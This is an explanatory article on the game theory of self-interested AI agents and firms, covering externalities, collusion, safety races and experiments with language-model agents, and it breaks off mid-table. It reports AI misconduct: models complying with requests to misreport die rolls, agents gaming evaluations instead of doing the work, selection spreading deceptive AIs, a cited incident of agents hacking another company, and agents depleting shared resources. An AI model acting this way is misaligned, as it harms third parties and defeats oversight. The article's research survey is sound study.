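# How self-interested AI agents and firms gain from costs they impose on others

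## What does it mean to gain from a cost imposed on others?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who chose it. The usual example is pollution. A factory owner weighs fuel and wages against sales, but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stop coming. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) distinguishes the private cost, which the producer pays, from the social cost, which also includes what everyone else pays. An owner who considers only the private cost produces too much. An owner who has to bear the whole cost, and so takes it into account, has *internalised* it. Externalities can also be benefits. A firm that pays for research rarely collects everything others gain from its discoveries, so firms left to themselves do too little research.

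AI companies can be in the factory owner's position. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer releasing a model that makes cyberattacks easier. The developer earns the revenue, while victims and institutions bear most of the costs. Simple arithmetic is enough to see the problem when only one party is choosing. In most cases that matter for AI, though, several parties choose at once, and each one's choice changes what the others get. Game theory is the study of such situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the outcomes may be ones that none of the parties intended.

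### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a model of an interaction. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Social interactions* lists four ingredients: the players, the actions available to each, what each knows when it chooses, and the payoffs, meaning what each player gets from every combination of actions. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If one action is best whatever the others do, it is a *dominant strategy*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

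Self-interested agents here are AI systems or firms that choose what best serves their own objective and give no weight to others' losses. They don't need to have selfish feelings, so a purchasing program instructed to minimise its owner's bill counts as one.

Self-interest of this kind is often harmless. In CORE Econ's example, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between growing rice and cassava. Anil's land suits cassava and Bala's suits rice, and if both sell the same crop, its price falls. Cassava is Anil's dominant strategy and rice is Bala's, so each gets a payoff of 4, the best result either could get. Although each considers only himself, Anil's choice of cassava raises Bala's income from 3 to 4, because Anil isn't selling rice too.

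### Ten agents and one tempting action

Suppose each of ten agents can act or refrain. Acting earns the agent 3 but costs each of the ten, including itself, 1. If *k* of the other nine act, an agent that also acts gets 3 − (*k* + 1) = 2 − *k*, and an agent that refrains gets −*k*.

| Others who act | Payoff from acting | Payoff from refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 |
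| 9 | −7 | −9 |

Acting is better by 2 in every row, so it is a dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which all ten act. Each then gets 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have got 0 if all ten had refrained. An outcome is *Pareto inefficient* if some other possible outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. This equilibrium is Pareto inefficient because all ten players would be better off if they all refrained.

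A single act gives the actor 3 and destroys 10, a net loss of 7 to the group, but the actor bears only 1 of the 10. The other 9 are an externality, and a charge of 9 on each act would make the actor internalise it. No agent is making a mistake by acting, since even one that understands all this would get −9 instead of −7 if it refrained while the rest acted.

In the standard definition, from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a social dilemma is a game in which each individual gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0.

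Whether there is a dilemma depends on the sizes of the gain and the harm. If the group shrinks from ten to two, the same action creates 3 and destroys 2. Both agents act, both end at 1, and neither has grounds for complaint. Dawes made this correction to the biologist Garrett Hardin's account of herdsmen who ruin a common pasture. The harm each extra animal does to the others must exceed its owner's gain, not just be greater than zero. In his example, a pasture carries ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, and an eleventh brings every bull down to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, a gain of 800, while the pasture carries 9,900 pounds instead of 10,000.

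This can happen even when the agents' goals are close. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both choose 6, an agent gains by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each. Each agent's objective stays within 4 points of what the service's users want, yet the only equilibrium is the worst service available.

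### When the game repeats

Agents that meet again have future payoffs to lose. A *repeated game* is one that the same players play over and over. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to the present one. A patient player's δ is close to 1.

Suppose the ten agents follow a grim trigger rule, under which each agent refrains until someone acts, and then acts in every later period. An agent that keeps to the rule gets 0 in every period. An agent that breaks it gets 2 today and −7 in every period after, which is worth 2 − 7δ/(1 − δ). This is no better than 0 when δ is at least 2/9, or about 0.22, so even fairly impatient agents can sustain restraint without a contract or an enforcer.

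Repetition can sustain restraint only if the agents can see who acted and the game has no known last round. If there is a known last round, acting is dominant in it, so agents can't use that round to reward restraint in the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The threshold is also sharp, since the threat deters everyone at δ = 0.23 and no one at 0.21. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to simulations of players on a social network in which cooperation switched from everybody to nobody as the parameters changed gradually. Repetition makes restraint possible but not necessarily likely, because everyone acting in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are.

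### Four ways to gain at others' cost

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents partly by whether people want the agents to cooperate. It uses "conflict" for any Pareto-inefficient outcome among agents with partly opposed goals, and "collusion" for unwanted cooperation. A finer division into four patterns helps trace who gains and who loses, and small changes to the ten-agent game produce all four.

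**Overuse of a shared resource.** This is the game as it stands, in which the players and the victims are the same ten agents. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening when competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty, even though every system has done its job. This scenario has the same structure as the game in the table above. If the ten players cooperate, each one's payoff rises from −7 to 0, and no one else is harmed.

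**Races that create a hazard.** Suppose the ten are developers and the action is skipping a month of safety tests. The 3 is the value of reaching the market early, and the cost of 1 is now an expected loss from a slightly greater chance of disaster. A disaster can also harm people outside the industry, so suppose there are 90 outsiders (people who bear a cost of the game but don't play it) who each lose 1 as well. Each act now creates 3 and destroys 100. Cooperation among the developers still helps both them and the outsiders, but it may not go far enough. If the month were worth 12 to a developer, the ten would gain 12 − 10 = 2 from each act. An agreement that served all ten perfectly would then let everyone skip the tests, and outsiders would lose 90 each time a developer did.

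**Collusion against outsiders.** Here the ten are sellers and the action is a price cut. A cut wins the seller 3 from new buyers, but it lowers prices across the market, which takes 1 in profit margin from each of the ten. The sellers' payoffs are the same as in the table above, and the equilibrium is bad for them. Their existing customers, however, keep the 10 that sellers lose in margins, so each price cut is worth +3 to sellers and customers together. If the sellers learn to cooperate and leave prices high, they recover 70 between them and customers lose 100. The patience that protects a pasture can also keep prices high. Conitzer and Oesterheld, whose research programme aims to make AI agents cooperate, note that people generally don't want them to cooperate on pricing.

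The ten players have the same payoffs among themselves in the pasture and in the market, so the statement "AI agents should learn to cooperate" is neither true nor false until someone specifies who is outside the group.

**Deliberate harm** produces the attacker's gain, whereas in the other patterns the damage is a by-product. The herdsman would still want the extra bull if it ate nothing. Suppose one agent spends 1 to disable a rival's service. The rival loses 5, of which 3 goes to the attacker as new business. The attacker gains 2 overall, and the pair together lose 3. Without the rival's loss, the attacker would have spent 1 for nothing. A threat can work the same way without any damage being done, if the rival pays to be left alone. Hammond and colleagues count such coercion among the conflicts that more capable AI could bring, for instance when an agent hacks another system to limit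 its resources. A truce would benefit both agents, though two agents can also make peace in order to attack a third.

### Harms of a different kind

Plenty of harm involving AI agents fits none of these patterns, and the remedies differ, so it is worth keeping the kinds apart.

An accident is not in itself a case of gaining from a cost imposed on others. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction has hurt someone and gained nothing, and its owner would gladly pay to prevent a repeat. The remedy is better engineering. But a decision that led to the accident can still count. If the owner skipped the tests that would have caught the fault because testing was expensive and the files belonged to somebody else, the deletion is still an accident, but skipping the tests was a choice with an externality.

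Agents with the same goal can also fail because they coordinate badly. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a driving experiment with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, which they specified as pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. Neither driver gained from blocking the emergency vehicle, and if they had been able to agree on a side, neither would have had a reason to switch. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to fade as agents get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability may make matters worse where incentives conflict.

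The last distinction, and the one people most often miss, is between a *real* externality, which uses up or damages something such as fish, clean air or a working computer network, and a *pecuniary* one, which affects others only through prices. It goes back to Jacob Viner in 1932. Suppose a firm supplies a service that costs it 6 and sells it for 8. A newcomer with a better AI system supplies the same service at a cost of 3 and sells it for 5. The old firm loses its profit of 2, the buyer saves 3, and the newcomer earns 2, so the three together are better off by 3, which is the saving in cost. The old firm's loss is an externality under the broad definition that Dawes takes from the economist James Buchanan (any effect on others to which they did not explicitly agree), but it is pecuniary because it comes entirely from the lower price. Ordinary competition produces such losses every day,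 so a rule against causing them would forbid doing anything better than the incumbent.

Collusion also harms customers through the price, but not all of their loss is a transfer to sellers. In the sellers' game, customers lose 100 and sellers gain a net 70 through their margins. The other 30 is the value of sales to new buyers that never take place, which is a real loss to the group as a whole. The transfer also matters to anyone who cares whether buyers or colluding sellers hold the money, but that is a judgement about distribution and needs its own argument.

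### What the models assume

The results so far are deduced from the games, so they apply to AI agents only to the extent that the agents resemble the players. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* gives the standard assumptions, which are that the structure of the game is common knowledge (all know it, all know that all know it, and so on) and that it is also common knowledge that every player maximises its expected payoff. Some results need much less. In the one-shot ten-agent game, acting is dominant, so an agent need only know its own payoffs and pursue them. The grim trigger requires more, because each agent has to predict how the rest will react. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when agents plan with mistaken models of one another, makes the general point that an equilibrium prediction is only as good as the payoffs and capabilities it assumes.

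A second assumption is that each agent has consistent goals. The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of items. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Cycles like this were too strong to be noise around a single ranking, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used other models and questions and found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of choices it had not been fitted to. They then had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations,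 promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to try hard improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. A model's stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to its payoffs in a game. This matters less for agents whose owners have given them an explicit goal, such as profit, as in most of the games that follow.

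Third, players give best responses. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the tenth and last round, where defecting is dominant and nobody can retaliate, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, though it had cooperated in most earlier rounds. Opus may have failed to reason through the game, or it may have been pursuing more than the points in Affonso's table. Dawes separated the payoffs in the table from the utilities that move the player, noting that most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. The figures cannot safely be applied to these models' successors, since cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to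 1.5% within a few generations.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on matching pennies, where best responses are harder to find. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each must be unpredictable. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option to eight times the base prize. In equilibrium that player should still choose the option half the time, because an opponent who expects it will avoid it. Six current models, with reasoning switched on, chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, and people in the original experiment chose it 96% of the time, so an opponent who knew this could win nearly every round.

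Theory also doesn't settle whether agents that start away from equilibrium will reach it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated play if they update their beliefs sensibly and eventually respond almost optimally to them. Experiments have to establish whether a given model does both. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no adjustment process meeting a short list of natural requirements is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game. An equilibrium is therefore best read as a description of the agents' incentives. How closely a particular agent follows those incentives has to be measured, and can change from one model release to the next.

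## Why would an AI agent act against the interests of others?

A game's payoffs describe what each player wants, and an AI agent's wants can arise in several ways. The agent may pursue what its owner wants, or something nobody asked for. It may also have the goals it has because systems with those goals were copied while others were not. Any of these can produce an agent that gives no weight to others' losses, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

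### Loyalty to an owner

Descriptions of AI alignment often don't specify whose goals the system should serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and *social alignment* if they are consistent with the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. A system can have the first without the second when it creates externalities, which are effects on people other than its operator. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a model that recommends posts on a social network so as to maximise engagement. He finds out that it greatly increases political polarisation, and he leaves it running. The model does what Mark wants, so it has no technical fault to fix, but it is not socially aligned. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, the same model would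 have been a failure of direct alignment too.

Perfect obedience doesn't solve the ten-agent game either, since ten agents that each do what is best for their own owner will all act.

Social alignment permits an agent to cause some harm. Korinek and Balwit allow, for example, that two corporations may take customers from each other, because society accepts such losses as part of competition. Cases where society has no settled view are harder. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, no method short of dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into a consistent social one. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask a system to respect only the choices on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. This standard rules out gross harms but gives little guidance on contested ones.

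If owners were scrupulous, loyal agents would do little damage. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people stay honest when a machine acts for them. They assigned 597 people at random to four groups. Each person privately saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the number reported, so an honest reporter could expect about 35 cents and a shameless one got 60. People in one group reported their own rolls. Those in the others handed the reporting to a program and differed in how they instructed it:

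| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Turning a dial towards profit lets people ask only for money and leave the method to the machine, whereas writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes them spell out a lie. Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with the datasets and the dial for this reason, but they had not expected honesty to drop among people who wrote explicit rules. The four measures are not quite comparable, since a dial with seven settings offers more ways to be slightly dishonest than a menu of three datasets. The main findings held, however, when they compared the reported numbers instead. A second experiment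 let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Many human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

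Warnings helped, and the most effective was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the person's instructions. But this works only if someone has foreseen the particular way of cheating. All four models are now old, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems, and the stakes were only a few cents from an experimenter's budget. Still, the experiments identify two restraints that an organisation staffed by people has by default: a boss's reluctance to spell out something dishonest and a subordinate's refusal to do it. Delegating to a machine can remove both, leaving third parties without that protection.

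### An objective of its own

An agent may also work against its owner. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which every firm has this problem and asks how far ordinary market prices limit it. Pinter notes that such conduct can also harm other firms, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

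The economy consists of many small, identical firms, each with computing capacity *A*. An AI agent splits the capacity into *a*, which does useful work, and *b*, which goes to a task the owner never authorised, such as passing an evaluation without writing the software that the evaluation was meant to check. The owner then hires workers, who produce goods together with the useful AI. Owners know what their agents are after but cannot enforce the split. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

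*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The second term is the *proxy score*, an apparent achievement that is worth nothing to the owner. The weight ψ measures how much the score counts for the agent, and the logarithm makes each further unit of diverted capacity add less to it. The constant *b*₀ governs how quickly those additions shrink. The factor *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that strikes all firms at once. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its objective in useful work as in the unauthorised task. If ψ is small enough, even the first unit adds more in useful work, so an agent can have a misaligned objective and still divert nothing.

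Prices limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because profit is part of each agent's objective, agents then return some capacity to useful work, even without monitoring.

The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect. Pinter sets its probability at *q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where *X* is total diversion across all firms and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The disaster destroys part of every firm's income but does not affect the proxy score, since a coding agent can earn credit for passing a test today whatever happens to the firm afterwards. When diversion rises everywhere, profits become less certain and the score becomes relatively more attractive, so each agent, though too small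 to affect *q* by itself, has a reason to divert still more. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the score by the same proportion as profits.

The model has only one equilibrium when *q* is fixed, but it can have several when *q* rises with *X*. Pinter gives an example with three, at which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. By the formula above, the probability of the common loss is about 14% in the lowest equilibrium and 99% in the highest, although the economies are otherwise identical. Agents who expect little diversion also expect useful work to be profitable, so they divert little, while agents who expect a lot of diversion expect profits to be lost, so they pursue the score instead. The middle equilibrium is fragile because a small error in expectations grows with each revision. Pinter chose the numbers to show that multiple equilibria are possible, and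 they are extreme, with a disaster that destroys 99% of output.

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. In the one-sector example the market installs 1.0 units, while human welfare is highest at about 0.86. An owner who adds capacity ignores the fact that extra diversion makes the disaster likelier, and that this likelihood in turn encourages other agents to divert. The owner also ignores wages. When all firms expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more. The pecuniary externalities described earlier only moved money from one party to another, but here a change in a price causes a real loss because it changes what the agents do. A small coordinated cut in capacity therefore raises welfare, provided the risk feedback is not too strong. (Above a certain strength the comparison reverses.)

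A second sector can overturn the conclusion even when the feedback is weak. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. Software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Extra device capacity makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws software agents back to useful work. Total diversion falls, and the market has installed too little device capacity. A small charge on software capacity would raise welfare, while the same charge on device capacity would lower it. The device result held in 25 of 27 variations of the agents' reward weights, but it disappears if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other. A regulator would need to know which case applies before taxing capacity.

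None of these parameters comes from observing real agents. To gauge plausible values, Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to imagine 10,000 software firms over a year. They estimated how strongly agents would favour the proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. Each of their twelve central assessments implies a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion is largely an input. The model itself adds the effect of risk feedback, which raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. However, in two of the 36 further scenarios that the language models proposed, the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. The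 model explains how prices and risk could interact, but how much capacity real agents divert is still a guess, made here by the same kind of AI systems that the model is about.

### Selection by competition

Even if nobody chooses a harmful objective, systems still differ slightly, and those that get copied more become common. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a competitive economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software contains a number *h*, which sets how many copies of itself, software included, the machine builds before it makes goods for people. Each machine needs one replacement, so the efficient value of *h* is 1. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people can always unplug one. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine with a different *h*.

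The market can contain these errors if buyers can read the software. Nobody will pay for machines with *h* above 1, so their owners have no reason to spend electricity copying them, and they don't spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, a machine with a higher *h* gets as much electricity as any other, makes more copies, and takes over.

Ely and Szentes focus on the case between these extremes, where buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made. A machine with *h* just above 1 looks almost exactly like an efficient one, so the market hardly penalises it. Its copying advantage is also tiny, but as *h* approaches 1, the penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage, so slightly selfish machines spread. They prove that with any imperfect signal, however precise, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

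The theorem shows where such an economy can settle, but not how long that would take. Machines that make 1.01 copies for every one their rivals make need about 700 generations to outnumber them a thousand to one. The model also leaves out any authority that might notice the shops emptying and intervene before then.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers an economy in which AI agents do all the production, and asks whether they could police one another. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in new farms. A language model makes each agent's decisions by following a short written constitution, which the agent's trading partners can read. Selection favors agents that give less to humans, because an agent that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps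 it all. Agents also revise their constitutions after each round, and can replace principles about humans with advice about growth.

In the simulations, selfish agents soon replaced those whose constitutions required only sharing. Agents that also refused to trade with non-sharers lasted longer, but eventually collapsed too. Strict enforcers do badly once they are in a minority, because they lose most of their trading partners while still giving beer away. A "pragmatic" constitution, under which agents share and exclude non-sharers only when enough other agents do so, sustained more sharing, for longer, than the others Chassang tried. But humans get nothing from these agents whenever sharers are few. In human societies, punishing cheats can help a group prosper. In Chassang's economy, however, the humans are outsiders, and sharing with them slows the growth of the whole agent population.

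Both models assume that machines reproduce on their own, so they may not apply to AI companies, which decide which systems to train and run. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that the danger arises if AIs reproduce without supervision, and that selection guided by human planners need not favour selfish traits. Wheat and sheepdogs, for example, have succeeded because they are useful to people.

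But supervisors can select only for what they can observe, so supervision answers Ely and Szentes only to the extent that supervisors aren't fooled. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. If the reward has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself, the population ends up concentrated on the AIs that earn the highest reward the process can reach. If people allocate computing power by how useful each AI seems, and deceptive AIs seem more useful than they are, deception spreads along with usefulness. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement.

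Language models trained to please an audience provide a small test of this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and another language model playing 20 different people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. The table gives the results for a variant called text feedback, in which the writing model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last column gives the percentage of messages that contained misrepresentation (in sales pitches) or disinformation (in campaign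 statements and social media posts).

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. Other harms, such as populist rhetoric in the campaign statements, also rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The trained Llama's product descriptions also persuaded real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

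The effects are smaller than they appear in El and Zou's summary, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of messages, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. In one case, Llama on social media, training reduced disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, so some of the extra errors may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's taste. Still, the experiment shows that selection by an audience can make a model more deceptive without anyone asking for deception. The size of the effect is unknown in real markets, with larger models and customers who can return the goods.

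### Does an AI have interests at all?

An AI agent can be modeled as self-interested even if software has no interests. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they make no claim about what goes on inside it. Pinter's proxy score describes how an agent divides its capacity, and the calculation is the same whether or not the agent wants anything. This kind of model assumes only that the agent chooses consistently, meaning that it makes the same trade-offs when it faces the same options. Ely and Szentes assume even less. They represent a machine as a number, and the machine takes over because its copies resemble it.

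Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty than the absence of feelings. Today's models are only partly consistent in their choices, and a prompt can change an agent's objective. In the die-roll experiments, one added sentence changed GPT-4 from nearly always cheating on request to usually refusing. Changes in wording also shift the prices that language-model agents charge. A firm's interests usually change slowly enough for competitors and regulators to learn what they are, whereas an AI agent's objective can change overnight with nothing visible from outside.

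An owner who wants a better-behaved agent may need to change only one line of its instructions. But if any owner can rewrite an agent's instructions at any time, a year of good conduct is weak evidence of how the agent will behave next. This makes restraint that depends on repetition, such as the grim trigger, less reliable.

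## What happens when AI agents share a resource that each can overuse?

An agent that shares a server, a fish stock or a budget with others can harm them by taking too much or by contributing too little. Economists have a standard model for each of these two problems.

### Two models with numbers

In a *public goods game*, each player decides how many of its points to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a fixed number and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose three players have 1 point each and the multiplier is 1.5. Each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, so every player receives 0.5 and the contributor loses 0.5 overall.

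| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, a player gets 0.5 more by keeping the point than by contributing it. In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody contributes and each player ends with 1, although each would have ended with 1.5 if all three had contributed. A player who keeps the point while others contribute is *free-riding*, which means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it.

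With *N* players and a multiplier of α, each point a player contributes returns α/*N* points to that player. This creates a dilemma when α is between 1 and *N*, because each contribution benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. If the multiplier stays the same, a larger group increases the temptation to keep points. With a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed point returns 0.5 to its giver in a group of three but only 0.015 in a group of a hundred.

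The usual model of congestion goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour, while the narrow one takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone spends an hour. If a planner sent half the drivers down each road, the wide road would still take an hour but the narrow one would take only half an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. This split is the best possible, because the average time in hours, *x*² + (1 − *x*), is lowest at *x* = 1/2. Selfish routing therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it could be.

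This ratio, the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, is called the *price of anarchy*. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that 4/3 is the highest it can be in any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

Computer services often run smoothly until they are nearly full and then slow down abruptly, which makes selfishness more harmful. Suppose the narrow road behaves the same way and takes *x*¹⁰ hours. Selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour. A planner could cut the average to 17 minutes by sending about a fifth of them to the wide road, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

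### Language models go fishing

The price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the best outcome, but it takes experiments to establish whether language-model agents come close to either. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

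The five agents can each take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock. If one takes 20 while the others take 10, the stock recovers only to 80 tons, and the group has to take 20 tons less the next month to restore it. If they split that reduction equally, each agent gives up 4 tons. The agent that took 20 is then 6 tons ahead, and the other four have lost 16 tons between them.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models for up to 12 months on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o, the best of them, sustained the resource for the whole year in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. Most models never did, and many used everything up in the first month. Five agents that use up the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, compared with 120 tons each over a year of restraint.

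Poor foresight explains much of this. When the models chose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but the sentence also included the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

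### More reasoning, longer memory

Poor foresight does not fully explain overuse, because a model trained to reason at length can contribute less to a shared pool than conventional models do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward or fine one another and a group without sanctions. People in the 2006 experiment on which they modelled the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and three other conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. One explanation it generated cited the others' usual contributions of about 10 tokens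 and the lack of any requirement to contribute.

But these models differ in much more than reasoning. Within a single model, o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest, though the 12.6 comes from one run. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a fishery where they had to work out for themselves how catches affected their payoffs. When fish multiplied quickly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sustained the stock longer than any other model.

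Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *The Memory Curse* by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Two or three copies of a model played one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In the game where written reasoning reduced cooperation the most, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. But the same model cooperated fully with reasoning in the three-player public goods game, so the effect depends on the game as well as the model.

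They mainly studied memory. In theory, agents need some memory to sustain cooperation, because they can't reward restraint or punish overuse that they have forgotten. The table gives cooperation rates in the public goods game for four of the seven open-weight models when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | No memory | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
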